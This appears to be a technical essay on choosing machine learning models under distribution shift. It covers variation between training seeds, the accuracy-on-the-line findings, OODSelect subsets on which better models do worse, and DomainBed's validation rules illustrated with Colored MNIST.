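The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on clean ones. The finite size of the test set can't explain this, because with 50,000 pictures and errors that are independent from picture to picture, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points. BiT's extra pretraining narrowed the spread under pixelation but came with a wider spread under changed contrast. On ObjectNet and under changed brightness, the seed hardly affected either network's accuracy.

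The medical experiment concerned diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that Google's system screened for in Thailand. The researchers trained several networks that differed only in the random initialisation of the last training stage, and tested them on retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The networks' AUCs were similar on the ordinary test set but varied much more on photographs from the new camera. Any screening programme can face this shift when it buys a different type of camera.

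"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tested language models using BERT, a network that learns first from a large body of text (pretraining) and then from labelled examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). The experiment used five copies pretrained from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. On one task, rating how similar two sentences are, models with similar accuracy differed in how closely their ratings followed gender stereotypes about occupations. Part of the difference came from the pretraining seed, so a developer who downloads somebody else's pretrained model inherits an arbitrary choice that fine-tuning may not undo.

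### Shared failures and diverging ones

D'Amour and colleagues use the spread between runs to distinguish two causes of failure. If a shortcut lowers the expected loss on unshifted data, every well-trained run should learn it, and all the runs should fail in much the same way when it stops working. If several solutions fit the data equally well, the runs should diverge. A developer can address the second problem by picking the right run, but a shortcut that all the runs share calls for other data or another training objective.

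On the pixelated pictures, accuracy falls across all runs and also varies between them, but the shared drop is by far the larger effect. The average ResNet-50 run loses 56 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 50 runs should score about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, at 25%, which recovers only about a tenth of the loss. The pictures still contain enough information for much higher accuracy, since BiT averages 55.5% on them, but reaching that level requires a different pipeline rather than a better ResNet-50 seed.

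Agreement between runs is only weak evidence against underspecification, although divergence is good evidence for it. If every run of the two-sensor model starts with both weights at zero, then $d = 0$ each time and all runs end at 0.5 and 0.5, even though the line of equally good solutions is as long as before. Changing the seed reveals only those members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ that the training procedure tends to find.

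### Subgroups, shifted data and matched pairs

The study sorts stress tests into three types, and *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), which covers prostate cancer models, uses the same three.

A stratified test splits an ordinary test set into subgroups and scores each one. D'Amour and colleagues did this with classifiers of skin conditions, scoring them separately by skin type. The test needs no new images, only a record of each image's subgroup, but a rare subgroup may be too small to give a usable score.

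A shifted test uses examples from a different distribution than the training data, such as ImageNet-C or images from the unseen camera. Its score is on the same scale as the clean test score, so it is easy to use for selecting models. The score's usefulness depends on how closely the test's shift resembles the one in deployment.

A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on matched pairs of inputs that differ in one thing. Swapping the letters on a COVID-19 X-ray was a test of this kind. In the Google study, the researchers tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records by shifting the time stamps, which reflect the hospital's routine but reveal little about the patient's kidneys. Such a test doesn't need correct labels if the tester knows that the output should stay the same. Passing it proves little on its own, because a model that gives every patient the same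 answer would also pass.

### Choosing among tied models

Using a stress test to choose between models that are tied on the clean score is attractive because it should not lower clean accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) supports the premise that identically trained models can be tied in this way. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so their lead on the first half was almost entirely luck.

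Jordan then worked out how much of the spread between runs is real. If runs err independently from one picture to the next, the measured error rate has a predictable variance, and whatever exceeds it reflects real differences between the models. For a test set of $n$ pictures his estimate is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{real}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}(\text{error rate}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Var}(\text{error on picture } i)\right)$$

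with both variances taken over repeated runs. He applied it to 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with identical settings.

| Test set | Real standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, new pictures meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, a shifted set with many drawings | 0.181 |
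| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The measured standard deviation on the validation set was 0.118 points, so most of the variation a developer sees there is noise. If scores are normally distributed, picking the best of 50 runs improves the true score by about $2.25\,\sigma_{\text{real}}^2/\sigma_{\text{measured}}$ on average. For the clean score, that is 0.02 points, which is all a developer loses by ignoring the clean ranking of the seeds. Picking by the score on sketches would gain between 0.4 and 0.6 points on sketches, depending on how noisy that test is. This would sacrifice almost no clean accuracy, but half a point is a small improvement for 50 training runs.

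Identically trained models can also differ in how well they do on data from the training distribution. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT to recognise paraphrases, the runs had a real standard deviation of 2.08 points on such data, against 0.21 for the smaller version. When runs differ as much as the larger model's did, a developer should first use their scores on this data to separate the good runs from the bad ones.

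### A speech recogniser trained six times

In a speech recognition study, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that takes audio as input, on 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a corpus made from audiobooks. They repeated this with six random seeds. The resulting models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, another speech corpus.

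The seed with the best clean score was the worst of the six on Common Voice. Choosing it would have gained at most 0.04 points on the clean data and lost 8.57 on Common Voice. I would not read much into the reversal, since it would happen one time in six if the two scores were unrelated. The size of the gap is harder to dismiss, and three runs of a version with four times the parameters showed the same pattern, with spreads of 0.06 points on the clean data and 2.66 on Common Voice.

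Every run started from the same weights, so random initialisation played no part. The seed still affected the order of the training examples and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Disabling dropout left 78% of the seed-related standard deviation in the study's main measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups. The order of the examples is therefore probably the main cause, but Ginjala and colleagues do not draw that conclusion because they did not control every source of randomness in the hardware.

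The usual error bars show how much one model's score would change with other test recordings, not how much scores vary between identically trained models. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the six runs spanned 4.68 points, while the ordinary 95% interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. Enlarging a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the interval for one measure nine times narrower but barely changed the spread between seeds.

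Training on 960 hours of more varied speech removed most of the seed's influence relative to that of how strongly the model compresses audio, a design choice the researchers used for comparison. The seed produced the larger spread in 23 of 30 comparisons before the change and in 6 of 30 after it. The amount of data alone does not seem to explain this, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had widened the spread. These results come from one family of models, adapted briefly and at modest scale.

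### Which test, and how far its verdict carries

A stress test is a poor measure of robustness in general. A developer who chooses a model by its score on one gets a model that is good at that test, and the advantage carries over, if at all, to conditions that closely resemble it. In the Google study, scores on different corruptions were only weakly related across runs, and a network that coped well with pixelation was not reliably good with changed contrast. Jordan compared runs' scores on every pair of his five ImageNet test sets and found almost no relation, except between sketches and ImageNet-R ($R^2 = 0.14$), both of which contain many drawings. Runs that did well on sketches did no better than others on ObjectNet ($R^2 = 0.001$). Noise in the test sets weakens such correlations, but probably not enough to hide a strong one.

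The model that does best on a stress test may not do best on a second sample of the same test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of inputs for which software can prove that no small disturbance changes the model's answer. Across ten seeds, that share varied by as much as 83 percentage points. The correlation between the seeds' scores on two sets of test data was 0.96 for one dataset but only 0.46 for another. It seems wise to hold back part of a stress test and check the chosen model on it.

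Knowing what to test is harder still, but the tied models can help, because only inputs on which they disagree can tell them apart. In the two-sensor example, any input with unequal readings will do. Query-by-committee, an older method for deciding which examples to label, uses this principle, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* formalises the smallest test that decides between two candidates. A developer could run models trained from several seeds on unlabelled deployment data and label the cases on which they disagree. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* describes another approach, comparing which features the models rely on, and its own proposal uses feedback from clinicians. Comparing models cannot reveal a mistake they all share, so outside knowledge of the subject is still needed.

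### Comparing two pipelines from one run each

Underspecification also makes it harder to compare two pipelines when each has been trained only once, because the difference between them may come from the seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model, changing only the seed, and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually express. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) added this source of variance to a statistical test for medical imaging and found that claims of superiority then needed stronger evidence. An earlier analysis that it builds on estimated that 86% of classification papers in that field had a more than 5% risk of making a false claim.

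Single runs can still be informative. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to estimate how far to trust its answers. Results varied more between seeds as the shift grew, but the overall pattern of decline was the same across seeds, and averaging over three datasets cut one method's standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05. If one pipeline beats another by a wide margin on several datasets, a few extra seeds are unlikely to reverse the order.

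Choosing a seed, by contrast, selects one particular set of weights, so the choice no longer applies once the developer retrains. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training and changed nothing else. After 128 passes through the data, the altered network and the original disagreed on 5.14% of the test pictures, while two networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. A model's stress test result therefore provides very little evidence about its successor, even if the code and data have barely changed, so the successor needs its own test.

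## Does a better clean score predict a better score under shift?

Among Jordan's identically trained networks, clean scores did not predict which would do better on shifted pictures. But developers usually choose among candidates that differ far more in architecture, size or training method, and whose clean scores may be several points apart. There is a strong argument for choosing among such candidates by clean score, because on many image datasets their ranking stays nearly the same under shift.

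### New pictures for two old benchmarks

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object. They collected 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet this way and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 by a similar process.

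Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models' ranking hardly changed, as a few of the ImageNet results show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
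| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

A developer who chose PNASNet for its original score would have had a model that scored less than a tenth of a point below the best one on the new pictures. On CIFAR-10, the model with the best original score also had the best score on the new set.

The obvious suspect for the drop is overfitting to the old test pictures, since researchers had tuned their models on them for years. Let $S$ be the old test sample, drawn from $P$, and $S'$ the new one, drawn from a slightly different distribution $Q$. The change in a model's error then has three parts:

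$$R_S - R_{S'} = (R_S - R_P) + (R_P - R_Q) + (R_Q - R_{S'})$$

The first part of the drop is the effect of tuning to the old sample, the second is the effect of the shift, and the third is sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 pictures, sampling error is too small to explain the drop. Nobody can separate the first two parts for a single model. But if tuning were to blame, later models, which came after more tuning, should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old. Instead, an extra point on the old test set came with 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.11 on the new ImageNet pictures. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that would not affect which model a developer should choose.

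They attribute the drop to the shift instead, and a further experiment shows that a small shift is enough. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, differing only in how many workers had to have picked a picture for its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for the version closest to the original in this respect, 3.2 points lower for a stricter version and 2.1 points higher for the strictest. This detail of data collection therefore moved average accuracy by about 14 points, but it barely changed the models' ranking. On each version, the models' scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against their original scores.

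### Straight lines on a probit scale

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on clean data. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted scores that a straight line accounts for.

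| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The new pictures of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras absent from training | 66 | 0.881 |
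| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras absent from training | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing the hyperparameters, training for longer or using more data from the same source moved CIFAR-10 models along the line but not off it. The fit is much looser in the last row, which is also one of the more realistic shifts.

The lines are straightest on a *probit scale*, which replaces an accuracy $a$ by $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, so going from 95% to 99% is a change of 0.68 units, while going from 50% to 54% is a change of only 0.10. Some transformation like this is necessary because accuracies must stay between 0 and 100%, and a straight line on the ordinary scale can leave that range. For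 example, the line for the new CIFAR-10 pictures would give a model with 40% clean accuracy a score of −5%.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple explanation of where a probit line could come from, without claiming that it is the true one. Suppose each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each model $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and the model gets the picture right with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$. If the difficulties in test set $k$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, the model's accuracy there satisfies

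$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{jk}) = \frac{s_j - \mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + 1}}$$

On any two test sets, both values increase linearly with the same skill, so plotting one against the other gives an upward-sloping straight line. Suppose all pictures have difficulty 0 in the old set and 0.5 in the new one. A model of skill 1 falls from 84% to 69% accuracy, and a model of skill 2 falls from 98% to 93%. The better model loses fewer points even though the pictures became harder by the same amount for both, as in the re-collected test sets.

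The explanation depends on the assumption that a more skilled model is more likely to be right on *every* picture. A shortcut can make this false, because the model that has learned the shortcut best is the most likely to be wrong on pictures where the shortcut misleads.

### When the shift is independent of the models

Miller and colleagues offer a theory of their own that makes the condition for a line more explicit. Two equally common classes have labels $-1$ and $1$. An input in $d$ dimensions is the class centre, $-\mu$ or $\mu$, plus normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$, and its clean accuracy is

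$$\Phi^{-1}(a_P) = \frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}$$

Now let the shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and add to $\mu$ a step of length $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Substituting the new values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma} \cdot \frac{\theta^\top \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is the same line for every classifier. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last fraction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.003 when $d$ is 100,000. The classifiers then stay very close to the line.

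This argument requires $\Delta$ to be independent of $\theta$. An opponent who knows the model can choose $\Delta$ to point directly opposite $\theta$, which makes the last fraction −1, about 300 times its typical magnitude. There is therefore no reason to expect the clean ranking to hold under adversarial pressure. The same is true when candidates rely on a shortcut to different degrees, because a shift that breaks the shortcut does the most harm to the models that rely on it most.

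Even without an adversary, Miller and colleagues found exceptions. The most worrying is Camelyon17, a set of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a hospital outside the training data. The spread remained after averaging ten runs of each model, so the random seed does not fully explain it. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

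The pattern also broke when the researchers added random noise, equally strong in every direction, to the CIFAR-10 test pictures: $R^2$ was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. The theory predicts such a difference, because the linear relationship holds if the shift rescales the covariance of the inputs and breaks if the shift changes the shape of that covariance.

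Pretraining on other data can also move a model off the line. On the satellite images and CIFAR-10.2, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on the wildlife photographs they fell on a different one. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may have helped the networks handle unfamiliar camera angles, but they did not test this. A pretrained network and one trained from scratch can therefore have equal clean scores but different scores under shift.

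### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Even where the line holds, finding its slope and position from accuracies requires labelled examples from the new conditions. A developer can instead estimate them from *agreement*, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. According to *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, when the clean and shifted accuracies of deep networks lie on a line, the clean and shifted agreements of pairs of those networks follow the same linear trend.

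The developer can therefore measure how often many pairs of models agree on clean data and on unlabelled data from the new conditions, and fit a line to these agreement rates on the probit scale. Applying the same line to a model's clean accuracy gives an estimate of its accuracy in the new conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pair agrees on 90% of clean inputs and 80% of new ones, and another on 95% and 88%. The line through these two points has slope 0.92 and intercept −0.33. A model with 92% clean accuracy has a probit value of 1.41, which maps to 0.95 on the line, or an estimated accuracy of 83% in the new conditions.

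This helps a developer decide whether any candidate is good enough to deploy. In its simple form, it does not help them choose between candidates, because a rising line keeps the candidates in the same order. But if the agreement points do not lie on a line at all, the accuracies probably don't either, and the ranking by clean score deserves less trust.

Researchers first saw the pattern in neural networks and thought it might be peculiar to them, but the theory paper also finds it in linear classifiers on Gaussian data. It is still an empirical regularity and can fail without warning. If cats and dogs swapped labels, agreement between models would stay the same while accuracy collapsed. Models that share a shortcut can also agree on wrong answers.

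### Shifts that leave the shortcut working

The evidence for the line comes from particular models, training data and shifts. Sanyal and colleagues argue in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024) that noisy labels in the training data, combined with nuisance features that have no bearing on the label, can break the relation and even reverse it. A network can fit a wrongly labelled example only by giving some weight to accidental details of that example. These small weights may do little harm on clean data because their effects cancel out, but a shift that moves many nuisance features at once can make the effects add up.

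*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) raises another criticism, that many benchmarks cannot reveal the harm shortcuts do because the shortcuts still work in the shifted test data. Suppose the animal alone is enough to give the right answer in 80% of pictures, and two models get all of these right. In the other 20%, model A relies on the background and model B guesses between two classes.

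| How often the background points to the right class in the hard pictures | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (clean data) | 99% | 90% |
| 70% (mild shift) | 94% | 90% |
| 20% (shift that reverses the shortcut) | 84% | 90% |

A scores higher as long as the background is right more than half the time. On a benchmark with the mild shift, A's score would drop but the order would not change. For a deployment that resembles the last row, it would be wrong to conclude from this that clean accuracy is a safe guide and shortcuts are nothing to worry about. Salaudeen et al. therefore recommend testing robustness to shortcuts preferably on datasets where accuracy is *not* on the line.

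The criticism undermines only part of the case for clean scores. It means the line can't be treated as evidence that shortcuts are rare. But if most shifts in practice are like the second row, the clean rule does work well, and a test set picked because the line fails on it would understate how well the rule works.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

A shifted test set can also mix pictures on which a shortcut works with pictures on which it misleads the model. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for the misleading pictures. OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", another term for shifted. The method has five steps.

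1. Train a large and varied set of models on the same data. The researchers used between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, many of the datasets coming from the DomainBed suite of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.
2. Measure each model's clean accuracy, and record in a table $Z$ whether model $i$ was right ($Z_{ij}=1$) or wrong ($Z_{ij}=0$) on shifted example $j$.
3. Fix a number $S$ of examples to select, and give each example a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1. A model's accuracy on the selection is the weighted average of its row in $Z$.
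4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise $\text{corr}(\text{clean}, \text{selected}) + \lambda\,(S - \sum_j w_j)^2$. The first term is the correlation across models between the two accuracies on the probit scale, and the second keeps the size of the selection near $S$.
5. Use 60% of the models to find the selection and another 20% to choose among versions of it, and then report the correlation over the remaining 20%.

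The researchers count a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. The table shows the largest subset they list for four of their datasets, with its correlation and then its rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models.

| Dataset and shift | All shifted examples | Correlation / rank correlation, all | Selected examples | Correlation / rank correlation, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
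| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 55,000 | −0.46 / −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 25,000 | −0.96 / −0.73 |
| Terra Incognita, new wildlife camera | 6,122 | 0.89 / 0.60 | 1,500 | −0.40 / −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 0.81 / 0.67 | 250 | −0.30 / 0.35 |

For the chest X-rays, a plot in the main text shows a correlation of 0.86 for all images and −0.60 for the selected 55,000, so the reversal is either moderate or fairly strong, depending on which figure is correct. Either way, models with better clean scores tended to do worse on the selected images, which make up 77% of those from the new hospital. In PACS, by contrast, the selection covers only 6% of the sketches, and the positive rank correlation suggests that a few unusual models produce the negative figure.

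A trend can run one way on 77% of the images and the other way on the whole set if the remaining 23% show a large enough opposite trend. For example, if a better model gained ten points on the 23% and lost one point on the rest, it would come out 1.5 points ahead overall. A correlation also doesn't show how large the differences in accuracy are, so a developer who chose the X-ray model with the best clean score might lose a little or a lot on the 55,000 images.

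### Did the search create the reversal?

The researchers searched for subsets with a negative correlation, so finding some is weak evidence by itself. With enough examples, a search can pick out chance patterns in the answers of the models it uses. But the reported correlations come from models that were not used in the search, and patterns peculiar to the search models should disappear there. The two sets of models could still be similar, such as two sizes of ResNet, so Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the X-ray experiment with different families of architecture for selection and for testing. The negative correlation became weaker but did not disappear.

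The correlation stayed positive in random subsets of the same size, at 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays, 0.90 for 1,500 Terra Incognita pictures and 0.79 for 250 sketches. So a smaller sample does not by itself reverse the trend.

The control for difficulty gave mixed results. If the selected examples were merely hard, the examples that most models got wrong should show the same reversal. The 55,000 hardest X-rays did not, with a correlation of 0.84. But the correlation was about −0.4 for the 5,000 to 10,000 hardest X-rays. On Terra Incognita, it was −0.22 for the 1,500 hardest pictures, too close to the −0.40 for the selected pictures to distinguish the two in this experiment. Difficulty may explain part of the reversal in the smaller subsets, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since OODSelect reached −0.98 or lower on 5,000 to 10,000 X-rays.

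Labelling errors could also produce a negative correlation, because a better model would more often give the true answer when the label is incorrect, and be marked wrong for it. They are less likely to be the main cause, because vision-language models tested without training on these datasets showed a positive correlation of 0.94 on selected X-rays, and bad labels should have hurt the better ones among them too. The researchers warn against concluding that such models are robust, because both sets of images may have been outside their training distribution, or the models may have seen both, as much of the data is public.

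It is harder to establish what the selected images have in common. In Terra Incognita, the pictures left out tended to look like the training data, for example a bobcat in the centre of a daylight photograph, while the selected ones included half-hidden animals and infrared shots. In the X-ray data, the selection differed significantly from the full set in the patients' sex and race, and in the shares with support devices and with certain conditions of the pleura (the membrane around the lungs). These differences are consistent with a shortcut like the chest tubes that Zech and colleagues described, but they do not prove that the models used any of these features. The proportion of images without any finding was nearly the same (39% against 38%), so selecting more healthy or more sick patients does not by itself explain the reversal.

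### When the clean ranking is good enough

The controls make it hard to dismiss the X-ray result as an artefact, but the result doesn't refute the clean rule for someone who wants the best average accuracy at that hospital. Over all 71,433 images, better clean scores went with better scores under shift. The result matters to a hospital that also cares which patients the errors fall on, or whose patients resemble the selected ones more than the rest. A hospital can't tell from the clean score whether its patients resemble the selected ones, and OODSelect needs labelled data from the new conditions.

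A high correlation may also overstate how well the clean score ranks candidates that are all fairly good. In a set that runs from very weak to very strong models, the extremes can produce a nearly perfect correlation even if the clean score orders the top few poorly. On Terra Incognita the correlation was 0.89, but the rank correlation was only 0.60. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.60 means that the model with the higher clean score was also better at the new camera in about 71% of pairs. For one hospital in the Camelyon17 collection, the correlation was 0.80 and the rank correlation 0.48, which corresponds to 67% of pairs under the same assumption. The effect of the extremes may also explain why Salaudeen and colleagues measured a high correlation on tissue images where Miller and colleagues saw no precise trend.

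The clean score is a sound basis for choosing between models when they learned from the same data, their scores differ clearly, and they will be used on inputs that are new or somewhat harder but come from a similar source. This is often true for a developer choosing a classifier for ordinary photographs. The clean score is a poor guide when the models' scores are close, when their pretraining differs, when an opponent chooses the inputs, or when a shortcut in the training data could reverse in use. The last case is common with hospital models, and the five engineered pneumonia cohorts are an example.

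When it is unclear which of two candidates is more accurate under the new conditions, a small labelled sample from those conditions can show whether their ranking has reversed. If exactly one of the two is right on 10% of the inputs, 500 labelled examples measure the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of about 1.4 points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a reversal of three points or more, but far too small to check each group of patients separately.

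## Choosing a model for an unseen domain

Developers often have to choose a model before they can get labelled data from the new conditions. In the hardest version of this problem, called *domain generalisation*, a developer has labelled data from several source domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. They need a model for a target domain, such as sketches, from which they have no data. Researchers have proposed dozens of training algorithms for this problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noticed that researchers testing these algorithms often chose hyperparameters by different rules or did not explain how they chose them, so a reported gain might have come from the choice of hyperparameters rather than the algorithm. They built a test suite, DomainBed, to compare algorithms and selection rules on equal terms.

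The first version of DomainBed covers nine algorithms, seven image datasets and three selection rules. Within each dataset, each domain is the target in turn, and the others are the sources. For each algorithm and target, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and used each rule to pick one. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

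### Pooled, leave-one-domain-out and oracle selection

In *pooled validation*, the developer holds out a fifth of each source domain's examples, merges them, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the merged set. This applies the clean rule to several domains at once. It assumes that the target data resemble the mixture of source data.

*Leave-one-domain-out validation* imitates the move to a new domain. With $m$ source domains, the developer trains $m$ networks with the same configuration $c$ of hyperparameters, each on all the sources except one, and tests each network on the source it has not seen. If $A_e(c)$ is the accuracy on the left-out domain $e$, the configuration's score is

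$$\bar A(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} A_e(c)$$

The developer then retrains the best configuration on all the sources. This rule assumes that the source and target domains are like random draws from one population of domains, so that moving to a left-out source is about as hard as moving to the target. It also needs many more training runs than pooled validation. *OoD-Bench* (2021) gives the extra training runs as one reason for not using the rule, and adds that with only two source domains, leaving one out removes much of the training data.

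*Oracle selection* uses labelled examples from the target domain. A deployer facing an unseen domain has none, so the method serves only to show how good the available candidates are. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the target examples to evaluate each configuration only once, at the end of training, so a better stopping point could have raised the oracle's scores further.

Even limited use of target labels can distort a comparison between algorithms. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that oracle selection raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points over ordinary validation in four comparisons. In DomainBed, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three selection rules, so a gain of that size from target labels could make a useless algorithm look like an improvement. When Yu and colleagues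 required a single configuration for three target domains, the oracle's advantage shrank by 35% to 79%.

### One dataset behind most of the gap

The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training under each rule in DomainBed.

| Dataset | Pooled | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (coloured digits) | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST (rotated digits) | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
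| VLCS (four photo collections) | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home (four picture styles) | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet (six picture styles) | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Leave-one-domain-out validation averages 3.2 points less than pooled validation, even though it is designed to imitate deployment. Most of the gap comes from one of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, where a drop of 17.8 points lowers the average by about 2.5. Without that dataset, pooled validation averages 69.5 and leave-one-domain-out validation averages 68.7.

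Pooled validation still has the higher average on the other six datasets for all nine algorithms, including ordinary training, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. Researchers dispute what such benchmarks measure, but both selection rules were tested on the same datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against concluding that pooled validation is the right way to tune, since no algorithm tuned with it beat ordinary training by a significant margin.

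The oracle's lead also comes mostly from a few datasets. It gains 5.5 points over pooled validation on Terra Incognita, but an average of only 0.4 points on the five datasets other than Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST. With these 20 configurations, even a perfect selection rule would have improved results on those five datasets very little.

### Colour, shape and a correlation that flips

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST to show how a shortcut makes ordinary training fail. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is between 0 and 4 or between 5 and 9. A quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so a model that relies on shape is right at most 75% of the time. Every digit was then coloured red or green so that the colour matched the label in 90% of the images in one domain, 80% in a second and only 10% in a third.

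Suppose that the first two domains are the sources and the third is the target. Two idealised models, one using only colour and the other only shape, would have these accuracies:

| Model | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Both rules choose the colour model. A model that uses both colour and shape does no better in validation, because when the two indicate different classes in the source data, colour is right about 65% of the time. Leaving out a source domain doesn't expose the shortcut, because colour helps predict the class in both source domains. In DomainBed, ordinary training scored 10.0% on this target under either rule, which matches the prediction in the table.

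The difference between the rules arises when the flipped domain is one of the sources. If the sources are the 80% and 10% domains, for example, colour matches the label in 45% of the pooled images. Colour is then almost useless, so a network has to learn shape, and networks that do so score higher in pooled validation. Ordinary training reaches about 73% accuracy on each of the two unflipped targets this way.

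Under leave-one-domain-out validation, each network is trained on only one of these two domains. A network trained on the 80% domain learns to follow colour and is right 10% of the time in the other domain. One trained on the 10% domain learns the opposite rule and is right 20% of the time in the 80% domain. A configuration that learns well therefore averages 15%, while one that learns nothing and guesses averages 50%, so this validation method selects the one that learns nothing.

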